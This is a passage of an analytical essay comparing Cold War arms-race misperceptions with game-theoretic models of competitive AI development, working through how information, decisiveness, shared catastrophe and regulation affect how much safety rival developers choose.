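They could now explain why the Soviets had so few ICBMs. The first model was powerful and reliable, but it was huge and could not stay fueled for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. In the meantime they had built about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. There had been a race to develop missiles, but the Soviets had not been racing to deploy ICBMs in the way the Americans feared.

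The Air Force still disagreed in the September estimate, arguing in part that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated that it had many ICBMs. Rivalry had contributed to the ignorance by giving Khrushchev a reason to boast and the Air Force a reason to believe him. But it also gave the United States a reason to pay for the satellites that ended this ignorance.

### What the correction changed

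Ellsberg came to doubt the basis for several years of his work. He had joined RAND believing he was helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack, and was so sure of the danger that he did not bother to join its pension plan. He now reasoned that the Soviets' only chance to disarm the United States with missiles had been between 1959 and 1962, and that they had chosen not to take it. This made him question whether they were seeking world conquest.

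The September estimate supports a less generous interpretation, in which the Soviets still wanted several hundred ICBMs and were waiting for a better model. But a government determined to strike first would probably have deployed the clumsy existing missile anyway, so Ellsberg was right that the small force was evidence about Soviet aims as well as strength.

McNamara told reporters in early 1961 that he had found no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House because President Kennedy had campaigned on the issue. Yet the administration expanded production of Minuteman ICBMs and sped up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and another 656 missiles on submarines. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) conceded that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

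*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the false belief brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. That is hard to reconcile with the American schedule. In late 1957 the United States already planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961, but in September 1961 it had only about forty ICBMs of all types. The scare probably enlarged the later build-up more than it sped up the first missiles.

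The Soviets eventually built the force that the Americans had feared, and had about 1,500 ICBM launchers by October 1972. The American build-up may have encouraged this, but it was not the only cause if Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers in 1961.

The main safety margin the United States gave up was time to check whether a warning was false. The Gaither panel wanted SAC's bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, and the Air Force began programmes to keep some of them in the air. These measures made a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but a shorter reaction time left less time for that check. In October 1960, one of the Soviets' new ICBMs exploded at the test range and killed the commander of their missile forces. Secret sources reported hundreds of deaths and injuries. Parkinson and Potter attribute the explosion to a malfunction, so it is not clear evidence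 that the Soviets had cut precautions.

### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, made the American advantage public in a speech that Kennedy had approved. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts. Gilpatric said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He later told WGBH that the administration wanted to reassure its allies and to show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak.

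Ellsberg, who had influenced the speech, came to think it had done harm. Four days before the speech, Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and the Soviets took the speech as a deliberately humiliating reply. *Are you really in a race?*, which follows Ellsberg's account here, describes two nuclear tests as the immediate Soviet response. One, on 30 October, was the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear explosion ever. The essay also suggests that the speech contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

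The speech cannot have been the main reason for the Tsar Bomba, because nine days is too short to prepare such a test and the September estimate already mentions Soviet statements about a 100-megaton weapon. The link with Cuba is more plausible. While Americans believed in the missile gap, Khrushchev had some of the bargaining power of a large ICBM force without building one. Once they publicly dropped that belief, he had more reason to find a quick substitute, and medium-range missiles in Cuba could reach the United States. But he would have been short of ICBMs even if Gilpatric had said nothing, so the speech was at most one cause among several.

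### Bombers and biological weapons

False beliefs about a rival also drove two other build-ups. In July 1955 American observers counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air show, and intelligence analysts then predicted a force of about 500 long-range bombers. CIA economists later worked out from tail numbers that the factory was making the planes in batches of five, not ten. *Are you really in a race?* reports that the Soviets built only 93 in total, while the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500. In the essay's other example, President Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and the United States destroyed its stocks, but the Soviet Union did not believe this and assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning the weapons. Partly for this reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty itself and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

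### Why AI is harder to count

Satellites could correct the missile estimates because early ICBMs needed large, fixed bases. The base at Yur'ya had eight launchers and its own railway spur, and took more than two years to build. A photograph therefore showed roughly how many missiles a base would have and when it would be ready. This helped analysts forecast as well as count. In September 1961 they predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

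A satellite photograph of a data centre gives some idea of how much computing power it contains, but not of what the models running there can do. A better training method can make a model more capable without any change to the building, and its owner can copy the finished model to another site. Estimates of how far China is behind the United States therefore rely heavily on the models that companies choose to release. It is even harder to show that a rival has no secret, more advanced AI system. In 1961 analysts could rule out a large hidden missile force by searching the places where it would have to be, but no comparable search exists for AI.

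## A model in which ignorance makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, found that disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. By contrast, Americans who knew too little about a rival in 1942 and 1957 sped up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replied in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the 2013 result depends on how reliably the best performer wins. In their model, openness between rivals is safer than secrecy unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

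### The set-up

In the 2013 model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner builds an AI.

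Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 1, the weakest team with no precautions ties with the strongest team at full safety, since both score 0. If *µ* is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to losing.

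They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach one gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

### When no team knows any capability

Suppose the teams know *µ*, *e* and *n* but nobody's capability, not even their own. They are all in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

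1. **The chance that the cut decides the race.** The cut adds *ε* to the team's score, which matters only if its strongest rival was ahead by less than *ε*. With two teams, the rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width *µ*, so the chance that it falls in a gap of width *ε* is about *ε*/*µ*. With more teams, the strongest rival's capability has probability density (*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻²/*µ*ⁿ⁻¹ at *x*. The average of this from 0 to *µ* is 1/*µ*, so the answer is the same.
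2. **The benefit.** Winning is worth *s*, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *ε·se*/*µ*.
3. **The cost.** With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *e* and *µ* are both 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 when there are two teams and *s* = 0.2 when there are five.

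The benefit of a cut is proportional to *s*, because when everyone is less safe, the winner is more likely to cause a disaster and there is less to gain from winning. The teams therefore stop cutting before they reach zero. If they all started below *µ*/(*en*), each would gain by adding precautions.

### When teams know more

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others'. A team now wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/*µ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Let *s*′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. Scores then rise with capability at the rate 1 − *s*′, so a cut of *ε* lets a team overtake rivals whose capability is up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′) above its own. Setting the gain equal to the cost as before gives

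*se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′).

The solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with *e* = 1, *s* = *x*/2.

Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones. But even the strongest possible team, with *x* = *µ*, is no more careful than it would have been without knowing its capability, because *µ*/(*en* − *e* + 1) is never larger than *µ*/(*en*) when *e* is at most 1. So learning its own capability can lower a team's safety but cannot raise it. This happens because capable teams give up part of their advantage to be safer, which brings the scores closer together and makes a small cut in safety more likely to decide the race.

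In the public-information case, every team knows every capability, and only the gap *∆* between the top two matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *∆*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *∆* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *∆*, which means *s* ≤ *∆*/*e*.

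The leader chooses a safety level of *∆*/*e*, or 1 if the gap *∆* is larger than *e*. It always wins, but a close rival forces it to choose a low safety level to do so. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and a disaster is 90 percent likely.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. For two teams the formulas are fairly short:

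- **No information:** 1 − *µ*/(2*e*), or 0 if *µ* is at least 2*e*.
- **Private information:** 1 − 2*µ*/(3(1 + *e*)) if *µ* is less than 1 + *e*, and (1 + *e*)²/(3*µ*²) otherwise.
- **Public information:** *e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²), if *µ* is at least *e*.

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
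| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The two cases tie in the top row, where *µ* is 1. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, and the average gap between the two teams is 1/3. The winner's safety is half its capability in the private case and equal to the gap in the public case, so it averages 1/3 in both.

Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern the curse of too much information and class it as an information hazard. The first column is the safest in every row, but in the last row, where enmity is lower, letting the teams see each other's capabilities reduces the risk from 0.56 to 0.42. A runner-up with less enmity toward its rival gives up readily once it knows it is behind. In the private case it doesn't know this, so it takes more risk.

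When capability matters a lot, public information is more dangerous than private information. At *e* = 0.5 this happens once *µ* exceeds 5/3. With private information, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which means that all the teams are weak. The probability that all *n* teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/*µ*ⁿ. With public information, the winner takes risks if even one rival is close behind, and the probability of this falls only in proportion to 1/*µ*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information.

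Adding teams increases the danger in the no-information and public cases. In the private case it can reduce the danger slightly, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, but with *µ* = 1 it raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

### Which kind of ignorance helps

In this model, "no information" means that a team does not know its own capability, and most of the benefit of ignorance comes from not knowing that. In the table, the risk rises by between 0.17 and 0.56 when a team learns its own capability. When it also learns its rival's, the risk stays the same in the first row, rises by 0.08 in the second, and falls by 0.14 in the third. The model therefore gives only weak support for hiding progress from competitors, though that might be the most natural conclusion to draw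 from it.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were almost this ignorant about their own position. Researchers knew what resources and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which methods would work, so they could not tell how well placed they were. This is much less true of companies that now sell AI systems and publish benchmark scores with each release. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower limit on what a competitor could know, and expect real states to have at least some idea of how to build a new technology.

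The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), offers the results as a guide to safer development only if they hold in more realistic models.

### When the best performer can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. They argue that research involves luck, so a weaker competitor sometimes makes the discovery first. Their model has two states competing for a powerful military technology. If one state's performance (capability minus safety) is ahead of the other's by *d*, it wins with probability

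1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

Decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance whatever either does. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 73 percent at *m* = 5 and 98 percent at *m* = 20. In the limit as *m* goes to infinity, the leader always wins and the model becomes the two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

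Luck makes the race safer because it makes cutting corners less rewarding. In the 2013 model, two states that know they are exactly equal drop all precautions, because the gap between them is zero. When luck also affects who wins, a safety cut of *ε* raises a state's chance of winning by *εm*/4, which adds *εmse*/4 to its expected payoff. The cut also lowers that payoff by *ε*/2, since the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/(*me*). At *e* = 1, the equal rivals therefore choose a safety level of 0.1 if *m* is 20, 0.4 if *m* is 5, and full safety if *m* is 2 or less.

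The same thing happens when the states know nothing. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster is 0.50 in the perfectly decisive race, 0.31 at *m* = 5 and zero at *m* = 2. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that in the no-information and private cases the risk always rises with decisiveness, unless it is zero. They prove a weaker result for the public case, but in their simulations the risk rises sharply with decisiveness and then declines slightly once *m* passes about 20.

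Knowing a rival's capability can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the state behind has little chance of catching up even if the leader takes precautions. But states that learn they are close cut safety drastically, because a small cut could decide the race. The overall effect of revealing capabilities depends on *m*.

When *m* is high, close races do enough damage to make secrecy safer. As *m* falls, safety improves faster in the public case than in the private case. A leader that can see its rival uses its whole advantage for safety, so in the perfectly decisive race the two perform almost equally even if their capabilities differ. A little luck matters most to competitors that are almost level, and both respond by adding precautions. In the private case, the winner is usually well ahead in performance, so a little luck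 hardly changes its chances and the states adjust slowly. Weak states also keep taking risks because they do not know whether their rival is far ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the switch with *µ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9. At these values, the private case is riskier below *m* = 6 and the public case is riskier above it. This information hazard almost disappears in the limit where *m* is infinite, because the 2013 formulas apply there and both cases have a risk of 0.49. With a larger *µ*, openness would increase the risk much more. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness, as in the original result.

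### How decisive the AI race is

In this model, whether AI developers should reveal their capabilities to each other depends on *m*, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low in a new field, where researchers do not know which ideas will work. They expect it to be high near the end of a race, or when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. In a plain-language summary of the article, they noted that leading AI companies published their results and still invested significantly in safety, and took this as a sign that the race was not very decisive.

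That observation is now several years old. The 2023 article also cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and warned that hype about rapid progress could lead states to cut corners. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, and companies build new models largely by enlarging and refining the previous ones. By the article's reasoning, both facts suggest higher decisiveness, and so a greater chance that openness between close rivals is harmful.

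But a race with no finish line may not be decisive in the sense the model requires. If the second company can copy the first within months, a small lead does not win the whole prize, and the loser's payoff is closer to the winner's. In the model, this smaller gap in payoffs counts as lower enmity. Enmity measures how much a competitor loses when a rival wins, not only how much it dislikes the rival. Two bitter rivals developing slightly better tanks would have low enmity, because the loser would be only slightly worse off.

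Emery-Xu and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In this version, the winner's precautions count for a share *γ* of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. With *e* = 1, *µ* = 1, no information and no luck, each state's safety falls from 0.5 when *γ* is 1 to 0.25 when *γ* is one half, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. Assuming that the loser can also cause a disaster seems more realistic for AI, since a company in second place also trains and uses dangerous models.

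Another extension lets the states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A state that fears it less cuts safety more, and its rival then cuts more too. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to fear disaster less than democracies do, but the same effect would arise between a reckless company and a careful one.

### The historical examples

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their model to four twentieth-century cases, two of which they count as dangerous and two as fairly safe.

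| | Small gap between rivals | Large gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South African nuclear programme: low risk | ICBM race: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race fits the model fairly well. Before Sputnik, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority. The launch showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the Americans hurried to catch up. One satellite launch failed in December 1957 and another succeeded in January 1958. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reasonable example of the opposite effect. States such as Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers, and accepted access to peaceful nuclear technology instead of racing.

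The ICBM race fits the model less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took risks because it thought it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up by credibly revealing its forces. But in the model's private case, a state does not know its rival's capability but does know how likely each value is, whereas American analysts were confident in a false estimate. The United States also kept expanding its missile forces after it discovered that it was ahead, which a leader in the model would not do after learning that its rival was weak.

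South Africa is a doubtful example of a close race. It assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and its secrecy probably helped it avoid provoking others. But it was far behind both superpowers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not name a rival close to it.

They also use the Manhattan Project as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say what more effort would achieve. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the Americans spent heavily. This supports the idea that certainty encourages racing, but it is weaker evidence that certainty reduces safety. The main example of reduced safety is the decision to test the bomb despite Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere, which Bethe had largely answered in 1942.

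### Competitors that respond to each other

In both models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once. Real developers interact repeatedly, so a developer can also use information about its rival to hold back only if the rival does too.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and beyond a certain level of danger each firm would rather stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both always stop by that level. If they find out too slowly, the firm that stops first keeps falling behind while its rival, unaware, continues to advance. In that case, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there may also be equilibria in which they stop.

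Faster news does not always help. Suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a fanatic that would never stop. If news travels quickly, it is cheap to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas make it possible to work out an example with the values they use in their figures. Racing then causes a disaster after one unit of time on average. If each firm thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other is not a fanatic, the result depends on the average delay before a firm learns of a stop:

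- **Two units:** both firms stopping immediately is an equilibrium, and so is racing until disaster.
- **1.25 units:** racing until disaster is the only equilibrium.
- **Less than about 0.83 units:** racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because stopping first has become worthwhile.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, while a large one would help. This depends on the firms distrusting each other. If both are sure that the other is rational, detection only has to be fast enough. In the same example, any average delay under 15 units would then rule out endless racing.

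In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows the further the most capable system is ahead of it. Two firms can keep exactly level with safety research if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a violation.

Hidden internal models weaken this threat. If rivals can see a system only once it is deployed, a firm can cheat throughout the delay before its rival reacts. Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development. A firm that races in secret for six months then gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it keeps this lead even if its rival starts racing too. If the danger is low, no agreement of this kind is stable, however short the delay. If the danger is intermediate, an agreement is stable only when the delay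 is below a certain limit, and if the danger is high enough, it is stable whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators.

This is a better argument about disclosure between AI companies than the 2013 result, because it accounts for their ability to respond to what they learn. But it holds only if they prefer joint restraint to racing. Companies that would race anyway could use the same information as Armstrong and colleagues feared, to see how close their rivals are and how much safety they must give up to stay ahead.

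### Not knowing the danger

In all of these models, the competitors know how dangerous their systems are. In the 2013 model, the safety level *s* that a team chooses is also the true probability that its AI will work. A real developer can be wrong about how safe its AI is. With two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 and no information, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. But if the winner's real safety level were 0.7 and it had skipped the test that would have shown this, the risk would be 30 percent, even though neither team had chosen to take it.

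Not knowing how capable its own system is can make a team more cautious, because the team cannot tell whether cutting corners would be worthwhile, but a team that does not know how dangerous its system is takes risks it would otherwise have avoided. These two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate in AI, since a test of whether a system can break into computers measures both its capability and its danger. A developer that chose not to measure capability would also lose much of its knowledge of the danger, so this model of a race is not a reason to test less.

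Managers who discover that their company's system is more dangerous than they thought can delay it or add safeguards, which changes a decision that is final in the models. In the 2013 model, a team that learns about itself learns only how likely it is to win. This is another reason to doubt that self-knowledge makes real developers less safe.

Neither the 2013 model nor the reply to it includes a regulator, although the advice drawn from them often needs one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring research methods that offer little reward for risk-taking, and encouraging teams to merge. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest discouraging laggards from racing by sharing technology with them or paying them. To do this well, a government would need to know who the laggards are and how decisive the race is. It would also need information to enforce a minimum standard. If it could verify that every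 team kept *s* at 0.9 or higher, the risk would be at most 10 percent, whatever the teams knew about each other.

Both models deal with what competitors know about one another, so neither is an argument against reporting to a regulator in confidence. A company could report its capabilities and test results to a government without telling its rivals how close they were, though this would avoid the information hazard only if the reports did not leak. It also would not reassure the rivals, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement would need.

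## Why competitors cut safety: economic models and an experiment

Two recent economic models describe competitors that race to build AI even though they expect the race to leave them worse off. In both, a catastrophe would also hurt a competitor that had stayed out, so staying out offers little protection. In a 2026 experiment, people took more risks after their opponent took one, but they were no more careful when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 percent rather than 60 percent.

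### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

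A simplified model, which is not the paper's own specification, produces the same pattern. Suppose *n* firms have equal resources, and each spends a share *x* on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. A safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm *D*. If one firm chooses *z* while the others choose *x*, its expected payoff is

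[*z*(1 − *z*) − *D*(*z*² + (*n* − 1)*x*²)] / [*z* + (*n* − 1)*x*].

In equilibrium no firm gains by changing its share slightly, so the slope of this expression is zero at *z* = *x*. That gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)/(*n*(2 + *D*) − 1).

The table shows the results when a catastrophe costs each firm half as much as winning is worth (*D* = 0.5).

| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff of a firm that drops out alone |
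|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | −0.17 |
| 6 | 36% | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 38% | −0.13 | −0.19 |

The critical number of firms here is 2 + 1/*D*, or four. With six, every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI. But a firm that drops out still faces a catastrophe caused by one of the other five and gives up its chance of winning, so it stays in. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. The article suggests this could be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it as fast as they can. But they might simply believe that their own company is safer than its rivals.

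### What policy could change

A firm can sometimes make everyone better off by binding itself to move more slowly. In the simplified model with two firms, if one commits to spending 20 percent of its resources on speed instead of 25, its rival's best response is to cut its own share to about 23 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 25 to 22 percent, and the expected payoffs rise from 0.25 each to 0.26 for the firm that made the commitment and 0.30 for its rival. The commitment has to be binding because, once the rival slows down, the first firm would do better by raising its share to about 24 percent.

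This gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita notes that an industry-wide rule relieves each firm of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

Limits on computing power are less reliable. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. The simplified model gives the same result if payoffs lose value at 10 percent a year and a firm spending everything on speed would need ten years on average. Doubling every firm's resources then lowers the risk from 30.9 to 29.7 percent with two firms, but raises it from 34.8 to 35.2 percent with six. Firms that expect to gain from AGI are impatient for it, and extra resources let them move quickly without neglecting safety as much. Firms that expect to lose from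 it hold back partly to postpone the loss, but extra resources bring AGI sooner, so holding back delays it by less.

Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Under the model, a public AI project is also justified in some circumstances, provided that it puts safety before speed and so encourages private firms to be more careful.

The advice to have fewer firms depends on how the danger arises. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which everyone's survival is at risk once dangerous activity passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger in that model, but additional ones make everybody less reckless. Both models suggest that one firm would be safer than two, but they differ on whether three would be safer than six.

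The assumption that safety and speed compete for resources is also only partly true. A company whose AI agent deletes customers' files will lose those customers, so it has a commercial reason to prevent this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety work is often hard to separate from improving the product, and that fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many types of accident. But it argues that AI companies neglect rare catastrophes, which are the disasters the model is about.

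### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the stronger claim that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when competitors deploy AGI. Tan first released the paper in December 2025.

In this model, two competitors each decide whether to deploy. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is aligned with human goals and creates value *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Otherwise both lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

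- **Leader:** (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A competitor would rather lead than follow if the first payoff is higher. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both and cancels out, which leaves

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

But the leader's own payoff is positive only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because competitors there deploy even though they expect a loss. Suppose that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), *π* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200. Competitors want to deploy first once *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. If *V* is 50, the leader expects −10 and the follower −40. If *D* doubles to 400, they expect −50 and −80. Leading is better by 30 in both cases, so the worse catastrophe deters no one.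 It only widens the suicide region by raising the upper limit to 112.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts against striking and does not cancel out.

### Does the catastrophe really cancel out?

The result depends on what happens when a competitor waits. Tan assumes that its rival will deploy instead, and at the same level of risk, but either assumption could be false.

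Suppose that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that nobody gains or loses anything if neither deploys. With *S* = 0, waiting is then worth −*q*(1 − *π*)*D*, and deploying is better only if

*πV* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

If *q* is 1, the right-hand side is zero and Tan's result follows. For any lower value, the size of the catastrophe matters. In the example, a competitor should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to do so. That threshold rises to 62.5 percent if *D* is 400 instead of 200, and to 92.5 percent if *D* is 2,000. A worse catastrophe therefore deters competitors unless they are certain their rivals will deploy. American scientists in 1942 greatly overestimated the equivalent probability for Germany.

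Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can hold back if they would lose more from misalignment than they could gain by going first. Tan replies that the suicide region applies to a race already under way, where each side can assume the other will accelerate. Some races may be like this, but then the suicide-region model cannot explain why competitors start racing, because it assumes that the rival will race.

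The assumption of equal risk is also doubtful. In Tan's model, *π* rises with the time spent on safety research, so a rival that deploys later should be safer. If waiting raised the rival's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.85, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.05*D*. In the example, waiting would then be the better choice if *D* exceeded 600.

The same reasoning can also make a race worse. If a competitor thinks it is safer than its rival, it gains an extra *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂) by going first, where *π*₁ is its own chance of success and *π*₂ the rival's. Tan calls this the saviour premium. With *D* at 200 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, it adds 20 to the advantage of leading. The people most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry. Two rivals can also each believe they are the safer one. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic,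 OpenAI and xAI.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can slow down and speed up again is a better guide to how danger affects a race, because the rival's behaviour is not assumed in advance. The leader can reduce the shared danger by letting safety research catch up. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. Racing makes a firm's own profits grow at rate *α* and its rival's shrink at rate *β*. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium when racing leads to disaster at a rate of at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing forever is an equilibrium when that rate is no higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, so between the two limits both are equilibria.

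The two limits differ because a firm that slows down alone still loses profits to its rival's progress, whereas firms that slow down together avoid this loss. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the disaster rate is 0.9. Each firm's future profits are then worth 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research and 0.34 if both race. But if its rival always races, a firm does slightly worse by slowing down than by racing too, so each races if it expects the other to. A high enough disaster rate would make slowing down the better choice even against a racing rival. Faster safety research would also help, because it lowers both limits.

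This model probably understates the case for restraint, since its firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would race in fewer circumstances.

### Liability and shared prizes

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is a liability that only the leader bears, so it does not cancel out. It must equal 2*D* to make the leader wait as long as society would want, because each competitor loses *D* in a catastrophe. Nobody could collect after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the leader would deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate.

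In the example, 2*D* is 400, eight times the value of the AGI (*V* = 50), and no company could post that much. A smaller deposit would still help, since a competitor would no longer prefer to lead if the liability were more than 150.

The other proposal is to share the prize. The follower's share needs to be at least

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*),

which is 44 percent in the example. Several companies already sell advanced AI at the same time, so they may share more of the prize than Tan assumes, unless the first AGI brings lasting dominance.

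Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This again assumes that each side expects the other to keep racing. If a disaster frightened both governments enough that each expected the other to hold back, *q* would fall, and the race could slow even though the prize was unchanged.

### An experiment with paired players

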